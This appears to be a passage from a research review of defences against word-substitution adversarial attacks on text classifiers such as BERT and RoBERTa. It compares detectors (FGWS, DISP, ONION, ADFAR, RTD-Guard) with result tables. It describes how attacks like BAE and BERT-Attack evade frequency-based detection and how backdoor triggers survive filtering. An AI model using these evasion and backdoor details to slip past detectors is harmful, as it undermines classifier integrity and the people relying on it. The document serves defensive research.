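| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Times rarer | $d$ | $d$ without unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
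| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last column excludes substitutes that never occur in the training set. These do not explain the whole difference, because the remaining PWWS substitutes on IMDb are still about seven times rarer than the words they replace. On SST-2, however, the exclusion reduces the effect by more than half for every attack, so most of the signal there comes from words absent from the fine-tuning data.

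Even an effect size of 1.0 leaves a lot of overlap between the log frequencies of substitutes and replaced words. If both followed normal distributions with equal variance, a randomly chosen substitute would be rarer than a randomly chosen replaced word about 76% of the time. With an effect size of 0.4, this falls to about 61%. Detection is harder than this comparison because the detector doesn't have the original word and must distinguish the substitute from all the rare words in ordinary text.

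### Why attacks drift towards rare words

The largest drop in frequency came from Random, which does not search for damaging words. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from swapping in synonyms, however the attacker chooses them. Most words in running text are common, but a thesaurus lists common and rare synonyms side by side, so a replacement tends to be rarer than the original.

Suppose three synonyms occur 900, 90 and 10 times in the training texts. The most common one accounts for nine in ten uses, and both of its possible substitutes are rarer. If an attacker picks an occurrence at random and replaces it with either of the other two words, the natural log of the frequency falls by about 3.0 on average. This corresponds to a substitute about twenty times rarer than the original, even though the attacker has no preference for rare words.

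This may also explain why PWWS shows the smallest drop. It targets words that affect the classification, such as "wonderful". These are already less common than many randomly chosen words, so their frequency has less room to drop.

The search could still add to the drift toward rare words, since a classifier has had little chance to learn what they mean. Comparing Random and Prioritized tests this, because they differ only in how they choose among the synonyms. Against RoBERTa on IMDb, the search made no difference, and the substitutes that occur in the training set had an average log frequency of 4.4 under both attacks. Against an LSTM, an older kind of network, the average was 4.4 with Random and 3.2 with Prioritized, which means the search selected words about three times rarer. RoBERTa's pretraining on a large body of text has probably taught it many words that are rare in film reviews,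 which would leave fewer unfamiliar words for an attacker to exploit.

An attack's similarity rules also affect how rare its substitutes are. Hauser and colleagues counted how often original and substitute words appeared in the training sets of two BERT classifiers. On AG News, the median count fell from 736 for the original words to 18 for TextFooler's substitutes, and from 889 to 24 for PWWS. For BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT's top 48 guesses for a masked word, the median fell only from 585 to 344. BERT-Attack has no limit on word similarity and a very weak one on sentence similarity. Hauser and colleagues suggest that this freedom lets it find words that do more damage, while stricter attacks have to rely on words unfamiliar to the model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the count also drops under Random, which involves no search, but it fits the difference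 between BERT-Attack and the stricter attacks.

Their counts also suggest how BERT-Attack can fool a classifier without using rare words. On AG News, 66% of the original words were relatively most frequent in news items of the correct class, compared with only 23% of BERT-Attack's substitutes. Many substitutes are thus ordinary words that usually appear in stories on another topic, so it is reasonable for a classifier to treat them as evidence for that topic.

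### Common words in rare combinations

A substitute word can be common and still look out of place next to its neighbours. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts sequences of words as well as single words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "impressed by" is a 2-gram. The n-gram frequency of a text is the average number of times its n-grams occur in the training set.

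Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, such as PWWS and TextFooler, on three kinds of classifier, including BERT. They tested on 1,000 examples from IMDb and AG News. The table shows the share of successful attacks that lowered, raised or did not change the average.

| Length of sequence | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
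| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Measuring the frequency of word pairs caught slightly more of the attacks than measuring the frequency of single words. One review said that children would "be impressed by this tired retread", and the attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning". This raised the single-word frequency, because "stunning" occurs 22 times in the training set and "impressed" occurs 6 times. But it lowered the pair frequencies, because "be impressed" occurs once and "impressed by" four times, while "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur. The measure stops being useful for longer sequences, because the training set often contains neither the old sequence nor the new one.

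These percentages compare each attacked text with its own original, so they are not detection rates. The average also uses raw counts rather than logarithms, so a few very common words dominate it.

Lu and colleagues found that rare wording hurts classifiers even when no attack has chosen the words. They made random substitutions in IMDb reviews, producing one version with lower n-gram frequency and one with higher. The classifiers did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, and worse on the lower-frequency ones. Training on low-frequency substitutions made the models much harder to attack. With a method based on word pairs, accuracy on attacked IMDb reviews, averaged over three attacks and three kinds of classifier, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, about the same as the 68.2% from standard adversarial training. Both methods train the model on many synonyms, so rarity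 alone may not explain the gain.

### Frequency-guided word substitution

A detector that flagged every text with a rare word would reject many ordinary reviews. Mozes and colleagues instead swap the rare words for common ones and check whether the classifier loses confidence in its answer. Their method, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), has four steps:

1. Find the log training frequency $\phi(x)$ of each word $x$, and select the words with $\phi(x) < \delta$.
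2. For each selected word, collect a set of candidates $S(x)$. These are its WordNet synonyms and its $K$ nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words used in similar contexts close together. $K$ is 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2, the average number of WordNet synonyms per word.
3. Choose the most frequent candidate, $x' = \arg\max_{w \in S(x)} \phi(w)$, and substitute it if it is more frequent than $x$.
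4. Give the classifier both the original text $X$ and the rewritten text $X'$. If $y$ is the class it predicts for $X$, flag the text when

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma,$$

where $f(X)_y$ is the probability of that class.

For example, RoBERTa classified the SST-2 sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the prediction to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS selected both substitutes as rare and happened to replace them with the original words, which restored the positive prediction at 99.9% confidence. The probability of "negative" fell from 0.563 to 0.001, so FGWS flags the sentence at any $\gamma$ below 0.562.

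FGWS can restore the original prediction without recovering the original word. In "first good then bothersome", the Genetic attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling" and changed the prediction from negative to positive, with 88.7% confidence. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the prediction returned to negative with 91.3% confidence.

To set $\delta$, Mozes and colleagues ran the Prioritized attack on separate validation texts. They tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the training words' log frequencies and compared how well each detected the attacks. They then set $\gamma$ using only the clean validation texts, so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of them. Because choosing $\delta$ requires attacked texts, Yoo and colleagues class FGWS among the methods that need adversarial examples for validation. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since any defender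 with WordNet and access to the classifier can run Prioritized.

Because the last step depends on the classifier's confidence, FGWS detects harmful edits rather than edits in general. If the classifier still labels the review with "proffers" positive, putting "offers" back would hardly change its confidence, and FGWS would not flag the review.

### Results against DISP

Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP, a 2019 detector that uses BERT to find suspicious words and propose replacements. FGWS and DISP had similar false positive rates, at 9.3% and 9.4% on IMDb and 11.4% and 11.9% on SST-2. The table also gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked texts before and after FGWS rewrote them. RoBERTa's accuracy on the unattacked test sets was 93.4% for IMDb and 94.9% for SST-2.

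| Dataset | Attack | TPR: DISP | TPR: FGWS | F1: DISP | F1: FGWS | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 63.6% | 83.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| IMDb | Prioritized | 87.8% | 92.0% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 41.5% | 85.9% |
| IMDb | Genetic | 70.4% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 47.7% | 80.6% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 66.2% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 41.0% | 75.4% |
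| SST-2 | Random | 66.2% | 61.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| SST-2 | Prioritized | 69.1% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 68.9% | 84.8% |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 57.2% | 57.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 59.6% | 65.6% | 69.6% | 74.2% | 57.4% | 78.2% |

FGWS was clearly better on IMDb. On SST-2 it was ahead on two attacks, level on Genetic and behind on Random. Short sentences have fewer words to work with. FGWS missed a third to two-fifths of the successful attacks on SST-2, except under Prioritized, the attack used for tuning.

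The TPR counts only attacks that changed the classifier's answer, so the Random rows cover few examples, because random replacement seldom changed it. Accuracy on IMDb fell by about six percentage points, or roughly 120 of the 2,000 reviews, and FGWS caught 83.5% of those. FGWS therefore works on rare synonyms chosen without optimisation when they change the classifier's answer, but the figure doesn't measure how it handles the many random replacements that left the answer unchanged.

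Detecting more attacks also means raising more false alarms. When Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to give false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacks on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the rate.

A defender might also rewrite every text with FGWS and use the classifier's new prediction. On clean IMDb reviews, this changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for RoBERTa, 0.0 for a convolutional network and +1.0 for the LSTM. Accuracy fell more on SST-2, by 1.8, 1.8 and 2.9 points respectively, probably because one bad replacement matters more in a sentence of 16 words.

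Replacing only the words missing from the training set is simpler than FGWS but less effective. Mozes and colleagues tested this method with the convolutional network and the LSTM, replacing each missing word with a randomly chosen related word from the training set. Against PWWS on IMDb, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 10.2% to 27.4%, whereas FGWS raised it to 70.2%. The two methods differ in which words they replace and how they choose the replacements, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of choosing the most frequent candidate.

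The tests also favour FGWS because Random, Prioritized and PWWS all take their substitutes from WordNet, where FGWS also looks for replacements. If an attack changes "smart" to its WordNet synonym "impertinent", FGWS can find "smart" among the synonyms of "impertinent" and restore it, since the original word is usually the more frequent of the two. Attacks that draw on another source of words are a better test of word frequency as a signal.

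### Substitutes that are not rare

FGWS can miss a substitute that is much rarer than the original but still fairly common. In one IMDb review, the Genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings". "Ancient" is about twenty times rarer than "old" in the training set (log frequency 5.06 versus 8.03), but it still occurs nearly 160 times, presumably enough to put it above $\delta$. FGWS replaced nothing, and the model still misclassified the review.

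An attacker who knows about FGWS could use substitutes as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks in this way and found them substantially less effective, because few candidate substitutes remained. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures. They also leave open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeed, though its first step would have little to select.

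BERT-Attack shows that an attack can succeed without making words much rarer. In tests by Hauser and colleagues, it fooled BERT on 79% of AG News items and 93% of Yelp reviews, and on Yelp the median word frequency fell only from 4,521 to 3,398. However, human judges rated how well its changes preserved the meaning of a passage at an average of 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.47 for TextFooler. Loss of meaning is a drawback if the attack has to get past a human reader, but FGWS doesn't measure it.

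People who write their own substitutions rely on rare words the least. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers edited IMDb reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier. They could see which words most affected its prediction, and they needed about 11 queries per review, versus about 140,000 for an automated attack called SememePSO. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) then compared word frequencies in the edited reviews that other people judged to have kept their sentiment.

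| Source of the substitutions | Average fall in log frequency | Times rarer | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 11 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 | 0.8 |

For example, people replaced "makers" with "producers" and "educational" with "teaching". Their substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every automated attack except Genetic. SememePSO had no failed attempts, but for each of the other four sources, word frequency fell by nearly the same amount in successful and failed attempts. This suggests that rarity is mostly a by-product of how attacks find synonyms rather than the reason they succeed.

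The human data come from only 43 workers and 170 edited reviews, all from one dataset, and the workers' English proficiency is unknown. Still, with an effect size of 0.2, frequency is almost useless for spotting an individual word. FGWS might catch some of the human edits if the substitute is rare, but neither study ran it on them.

Substitutes that a language model chooses to fit the context cause a different problem. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, tested FGWS independently on attacks against DistilBERT. They used IMDb, AG News and a set of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. These are the F1 scores:

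| Attack | IMDb | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 89.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| TextFooler | 86.0% | 87.0% | – |
| BAE | 65.6% | 55.8% | 29.4% |

On Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS caught only 18.5% of BAE's attacks. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, its F1 of 29.4% implies that it also wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones. It therefore did only modestly better than flagging texts at random.

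BAE's use of common words only partly explains why FGWS struggles to detect it. Hauser and colleagues found that BAE's substitutes on AG News had a median count of 4, the lowest of any attack they studied. BAE's counts vary more than those of the other attacks, and it sometimes replaces a rare name with a very common word, which FGWS would leave alone. But FGWS also has trouble with BAE's rare substitutes, which include fragments such as "oja" for "end" and "eses" for "guess" that have no synonyms in WordNet. BAE also replaced "enjoyed" with "cut", and no synonym of "cut" would restore the original meaning. FGWS needs substitutes that are rare and have synonyms close to the original meaning, and BAE's rare substitutes often lack such synonyms.

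The weakness remains in recent tests. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of only about 0.71 for FGWS against BAE on IMDb. The frequency measurements date from 2020 to 2023, and a search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat them or extend them to large generative models.

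## Whether a word fits its context

FGWS replaces only rare words, so it misses a common substitute even when the substitute makes no sense. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which "Old-form moviemaking at its best" becomes "Old-form moviemaking at its way". "Way" is among the most common nouns in English, so no sensible frequency threshold would flag it. It is wrong only because of the words before it, since "at its" should be followed by a word like "best", "worst" or "peak".

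A language model can measure how well a word fits its context, and scoring each word separately avoids the averaging that weakens whole-text perplexity. Suppose, as before, that ordinary words have an average surprisal of 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3, and that an odd substitute has a surprisal of 10. The substitute is then 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, whether the text has 16 words or 161.

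Long texts still cause problems, but now because they contain more ordinary words. If surprisals followed a normal distribution, about 1% of ordinary words would be at least as surprising as the substitute. That is an average of 0.16 words in a 16-word sentence and 1.6 in a 161-word review, so a long clean review would often contain a word that looks just as suspicious.

### Perplexity of the whole text

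In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-2 perplexity as a baseline on attacked texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the TPR at 10% FPR.

| Attack | AG News | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.89, 69.5% | 0.75, 43.9% | 0.77, 39.8% |
| PWWS | 0.87, 66.2% | 0.70, 33.3% | 0.75, 37.6% |
| BAE | 0.66, 23.0% | 0.65, 23.7% | 0.67, 17.8% |
| TF-adj | 0.66, 31.4% | 0.69, 24.6% | 0.63, 13.9% |

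Flagging texts at random would catch 10% of the attacks at this false positive rate, so perplexity is nearly useless against TF-adj on Yelp. Perplexity works best against TextFooler and PWWS, which often produce clumsy sentences. BAE picks words to which BERT assigns a high probability in the sentence, and GPT-2 presumably tends to assign them a high probability too. TF-adj allows only very close synonyms and checks the grammar.

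### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned perplexity into a score for each word, but for a different kind of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a classifier's training data so that a trigger, such as the meaningless string "cf", makes it return a label of the attacker's choice. The attacker then inserts the trigger into ordinary texts. ONION computes the GPT-2 perplexity $p_0$ of the text, deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what is left, and gives the word the score

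$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

A large positive score means that the text reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

In "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", ONION gave the trigger "tq" a score of 211.49. But the trigger "mb" in another review scored 86.88, while "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean sentence about a film's "soccer action". No threshold could remove "mb" and keep "soccer". The ordinary words that ONION removed by mistake were mostly rare ones, so testing whether a word fits its context still partly measures how common the word is.

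Qi and colleagues built ONION to clean texts rather than flag them, but their counts for BERT on SST-2 can be used to estimate how well it would detect triggers. It removed at least one word from 709 of 912 texts with a trigger and from 524 of 1,821 clean texts. Flagging every text that loses a word would therefore give a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 29%, which is far too high. Wrongly removing words matters much less for cleaning, and accuracy on clean texts fell by only 0.94 percentage points. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) does use ONION to flag texts, treating a large change in perplexity as the sign of a trigger.

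Comparing a text with a version of itself is also useful for replaced words, because it cancels differences in style between writers. Deletion works less well for them, because removing a substitute leaves a gap, whereas removing an inserted trigger restores the original sentence. "Old-form moviemaking at its" is unfinished, so its perplexity may be no lower than that of "Old-form moviemaking at its way". Deleting an odd adjective disrupts the sentence less, so the score probably depends on the substitute's part of speech as well as on how badly it fits.

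Attackers also tend to replace several words. *UOR* (2023) describes a backdoor attack that inserts several triggers, and suggests that perplexity stays high after ONION removes one because the others remain. Removing one word from a review with ten bad substitutes should likewise leave its perplexity high.

The score also shrinks in longer texts, because it compares two averages. In the earlier example of a text with a perplexity of 20, where one word becomes a thousand times less probable, deleting that word lowers the perplexity by about 10.8 if the text has 16 words but by only 0.9 if it has 161. The difference in total surprisal,

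$$n \log p_0 - (n-1)\log p_i,$$

is 9.9 nats in both cases. A detector for texts of mixed length would do better with this version.

Qi and colleagues themselves say that ONION has difficulty with triggers made by word substitution. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that ONION missed many more texts than it caught when the trigger preserved the sentence's syntax. Researchers still use ONION as a baseline against backdoors in large language models. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the CBA attack succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, after ONION had cleaned AG News texts, and the Sleeper attack succeeded every time. These results all concern backdoor attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial substitutions.

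### Learning to recognise altered words

DISP, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, learns from examples of altered words instead of relying on a general language model's probabilities. Its first part is a BERT model that computes a vector $T_i$ for each token from the whole text, followed by a simple classifier:

$$r_i = \arg\max_{c \in \{0,1\}} \,(w_c \cdot T_i + b_c).$$

The token counts as altered if $r_i = 1$. The weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ come from training on texts with known alterations.

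The second part estimates the original word's meaning. It masks the suspicious token and uses another BERT model to predict a 300-number vector from the two tokens on either side. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest to the prediction. Zhou and colleagues train this estimator only on clean text, by masking words and having it predict their vectors. It doesn't have to recover the exact word, since a near-synonym is usually enough for the classifier.

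Only the discriminator needs attack data. Zhou and colleagues trained it on character edits, which insert, delete or swap letters, and on two kinds of word edit, which replace a word with either a random word or one of its ten nearest neighbours in a word-vector space. DISP does not need access to the victim classifier's internals.

To test DISP, researchers made 50 altered versions of each text and kept one that changed BERT's answer or, if none did, the one on which BERT was least confident. This search is much weaker than TextFooler's. The table shows how well DISP found the altered tokens, which is harder than recognising that a text contains one.

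| Edit | SST-2: precision | SST-2: recall | SST-2: F1 | IMDb: precision | IMDb: recall | IMDb: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Random word | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Neighbouring word | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Replacing a word with a neighbouring word is the closest of these edits to a real substitution attack, and DISP did worst on it. A spelling corrector did even worse, with F1 scores of 0.15 and 0.01, because the substitutes are correctly spelled.

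The drop from SST-2 to IMDb reflects the false-alarm problem in long texts. IMDb reviews average 262 words and SST-2 sentences 19. If each text had one altered word, these figures would mean that DISP wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary words in SST-2 but only 0.3% in IMDb. Most of its alarms in IMDb were false even though it flagged words less readily there, which probably explains why it missed four out of five neighbouring words.

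Repair worked better than one would expect from these figures. Substituting neighbouring words reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 94.3% to 86.2%, and DISP brought it back to 93.5%. Zhou and colleagues credit the richer context in long reviews, which helps DISP choose replacements, but that doesn't explain how it could repair words it hadn't found. Perhaps changing other words was enough to correct the prediction.

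An example from Mozes and colleagues shows that a partial repair can be enough to restore the original prediction. In the sentence about the romantic comedy, PWWS had replaced "a smart sweet" with "a impertinent odoriferous". DISP changed "impertinent" to "little" and "a" to "the", but left "odoriferous" alone. RoBERTa then classified the sentence as positive again, with 79.3% confidence. Changing the article had some justification, because "a impertinent" is ungrammatical. Attacks that swap a word without adjusting its neighbours leave clues like this, which a frequency count cannot use.

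On SST-2, the main difficulty was finding the altered words. DISP raised accuracy under neighbouring-word edits from 65.6% to 77.8%, compared with 92.3% on clean text. When Zhou and colleagues restored the original word wherever DISP had flagged a change, accuracy rose only to 79.2%, so better guesses about the original words could recover little of the remaining loss. Training DISP on IMDb instead of SST-2 lowered its SST-2 accuracy only slightly, from 77.8% to 76.8%, but both datasets consist of film reviews.

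### Training the classifier to report anomalies

DISP needs two extra BERT models. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, add the detector to the victim classifier instead. Their system, ADFAR, uses the vector $h_0$ from which BERT predicts a label to predict also whether the text has been attacked:

$$p(\text{attacked} \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W_d h_0 + b_d)_1, \qquad L = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{attacked}}.$$

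Training minimises the sum of the two errors, so $h_0$ must encode both the label and the signs of an attack. ADFAR classifies the text as a whole and does not flag individual words. It can still avoid the averaging problem, because training can make $h_0$ sensitive to a few odd words.

ADFAR requires more of its user than DISP does. The user has to run TextFooler on the training set to produce attacked examples and then retrain the victim model. A company that rents its classifier could not do this.

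When ADFAR flags a text, it replaces about 30% of the words at random with common near-synonyms, starting with the rare ones, and classifies the result. The classifier is also trained on randomised texts so that it can handle them. ADFAR adds little processing time. Bao and colleagues measured 18.1 milliseconds per short review with ADFAR, compared with 15.7 for BERT alone and 38.9 for DISP.

Bao and colleagues tested detection on 500 clean and 500 attacked texts from each of two datasets. On SST-2, ADFAR detected 90.0% of the attacked texts with a precision of 88.0%, which implies an FPR of about 12%. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, it detected 84.0% with a precision of 90.1%, which implies an FPR of about 9%. They conclude that attacks of this kind are easy to detect, but their test used TextFooler, the same attack they had used to generate the training examples.

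Their ablation on MR shows what the detector contributes:

| Model | Accuracy on clean texts | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% |
| With attacked texts added to training | 85.6% | 34.6% |
| With every text randomised as well | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| With only flagged texts randomised | 86.6% | 66.0% |

Most of the protection comes from the randomisation. Adding the detector recovers 1.6 points of accuracy on clean texts but loses 6.8 on attacked ones, presumably because attacks that it misses skip the repair. The detector therefore improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up less than about a fifth of the input.

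Zhu and colleagues argue that detectors trained on attacks often fail against attacks they have not seen, but they give no results for DISP or ADFAR. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on MR at 74.2% under PWWS and 70.4% under Genetic, both higher than under TextFooler. Like TextFooler, these attacks substitute synonyms, so the test is not demanding. Accuracy after repair also doesn't measure how many of the new attacks the detector caught.

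### When the attacker knows about the detector

Members of the same group later built a separate anomaly detector. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, trained it in two stages. They first used texts with attack-style edits, whether or not the edits changed the victim model's answer, and then texts from successful attacks. The first stage trains the detector to recognize edits in general, and the second focuses on harmful ones. They trained a separate detector for each dataset and attack, so each was trained on the kind of attack it had to detect.

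They then made the attacks harder by requiring every attacked text to score below 0.5 on the detector. The last two columns show how often the attacks succeeded against BERT without and with this requirement.

| Attack | Dataset | TPR | FPR | Success without requirement | Success with requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR | 80.2% | 3.8% | 80.5% | 35.2% |
| TextFooler | SST-2 | 90.6% | 18.9% | 61.0% | 31.4% |
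| TextFooler | IMDb | 83.6% | 2.6% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| BERT-Attack | MR | 72.6% | 4.0% | 84.7% | 13.9% |
| BERT-Attack | SST-2 | 86.5% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 11.5% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDb | 87.2% | 3.2% | 87.5% | 18.9% |

Hauser and colleagues had found that BERT-Attack often uses fairly common words, which a frequency-based detector would not flag. A detector that uses context caught 87.2% of BERT-Attack's attacks on IMDb with few false alarms, so it cannot have relied on rare words alone.

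Wang and colleagues take the lower success rates as evidence that BERT is more robust than earlier studies claimed. But an attacker who can check the detector's score still succeeds with TextFooler on about a third of short reviews and two-fifths of long ones.

### Filling the gap with a masked language model

GPT-2 looks only at the words before a position. A masked language model such as BERT uses the words on both sides, so a detector can mask each word in turn and calculate

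$$s_i = -\log q(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},w_{i+1},\dots,w_n),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the word actually in the text. The mask keeps the word's place in the sentence, which avoids the gap that ONION creates. *MSDT* (2022) uses masked-language-model scoring as a defence against inserted triggers.

A low probability alone doesn't show that a word is out of place. After "The film was", hundreds of adjectives are possible, and each has a small probability. A word with a probability of 0.01 is not odd if the model's top prediction has 0.02, but it probably is if the top prediction has 0.90. The ratio of the word's probability to that of the top prediction is a better sign of a bad fit than the word's probability alone.

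This kind of score is weaker against BAE and BERT-Attack because their substitutes come from BERT's own predictions and have already passed a test similar to the detector's. Other replaced words in the text can also distort the context the model uses for its prediction.

A detector can also have the model replace a word and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. Wang and colleagues include this refilling among the steps they use to rewrite flagged texts, along with translating the text into another language and back. Zhu and colleagues tested refilling as a variant of their detector.

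### RTD-Guard

Like DISP, RTD-Guard (March 2026) scores every token with a trained discriminator, but it needs no attack data because it reuses the discriminator from ELECTRA's pretraining.

ELECTRA's pretraining uses two networks. The first, the generator, is a masked language model. The training procedure masks about 15% of the tokens in a text, and the generator fills the gaps with plausible tokens. The second network, the discriminator, reads the completed text and estimates for each token the probability $p_i$ that it is a replacement. With $r_i = 1$ for a replaced token and $r_i = 0$ for an original one, the training objective is

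$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda L_{\text{RTD}}, \qquad L_{\text{RTD}} = -\sum_i \left[ r_i \log p_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-p_i) \right].$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the generator's error in predicting the masked tokens, and $\lambda$ is a large weight on the discriminator's error. If the generator happens to restore the original token, that token counts as original.

The generator's replacements are plausible, so the discriminator has to learn that even a common word such as "way" can be wrong in its context, rather than just spot rare words or nonsense. Unlike the generator, an attacker chooses words to mislead a classifier, but both replace only a few of the tokens in a text.

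RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training. For a text $x$ it takes the five tokens with the highest $p_i$ and replaces each with a mask, giving $x^m$. It queries the victim classifier $f$ once with $x$ and once with $x^m$. If $c$ is the class that the victim predicts for $x$, the detection score is

$$S_x = \left(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\right)^2,$$

and RTD-Guard flags the text if $S_x > 0.09$, that is, if the confidence moves by more than 0.3.

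Zhu and colleagues say that squaring amplifies large changes. This amplification cannot affect the AUROC, because it doesn't alter how texts rank by the size of the change. Squaring also treats a rise in confidence like a fall, whereas FGWS counts only falls. RTD-Guard would therefore flag a clean review whose confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.95 after masking, giving it a score of 0.12.

In one example from the RTD-Guard paper, an attack on AG News changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the victim model's prediction changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with the harmless word "chief" earlier in the item. The model then predicted science and technology again, with a confidence of 0.96, so the probability of world news was at most 0.04. This gives a score of at least 0.25.

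RTD-Guard can work without finding every substitute. A story about an Olympic cyclist had eleven changed words, including "capita" for "individual" and "Domingos" for "Wednesday". Masking five of them changed the victim model's prediction from science and technology, with 0.63 confidence, back to sport, with 0.98. The selection is not always efficient. In another story, two of the five masks covered the remains of a formatting code for an apostrophe.

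Like FGWS, RTD-Guard misses edits that hardly affect the classifier's confidence. The probabilities $p_i$ alone could in principle reveal such edits, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how well that works.

The RTD-Guard paper describes its method as the first use of replaced-token pretraining to detect adversarial texts, but the main idea has a forerunner in work on backdoors. According to *WeDef* (2022), a 2021 method called BFClass used ELECTRA's discriminator to find possible trigger words in training data, then compared the classifier's predictions with and without them.

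### What matters in the design

Zhu and colleagues tried three alternatives to masking the five tokens on AG News. These are the AUROCs:

| Treatment of the five tokens | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Replace with an "unknown" marker | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| Delete | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Refill with a masked language model | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.972 |

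The differences are small, which supports their conclusion that choosing the right tokens matters more than what happens to them afterwards. Refilling falls furthest behind against BAE, where a masked language model may put back a word much like the attacker's. But that could be chance, since the gaps are about a hundredth and come from one dataset.

The size of the discriminator matters somewhat more. The three versions of ELECTRA have 14, 110 and 335 million parameters. Against BAE on AG News, the AUROC rose with size from 0.952 to 0.971 to 0.978, and the TPR at 10% FPR from 90.9% to 97.1% to 98.1%. The middle version had a higher AUROC than the smallest in eleven of twelve tests, but the largest beat the middle one in only seven, so the improvement is less consistent than Zhu and colleagues claim when they report steady gains with size across all attacks and datasets.

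A larger discriminator adds little time. For 2,444 AG News texts, the whole procedure took 28.8 seconds with the smallest version and 35.3 seconds with the largest, including 17.8 seconds for the two queries to the victim model. Computing GPT-2 perplexity for the same texts took 123.1 seconds.

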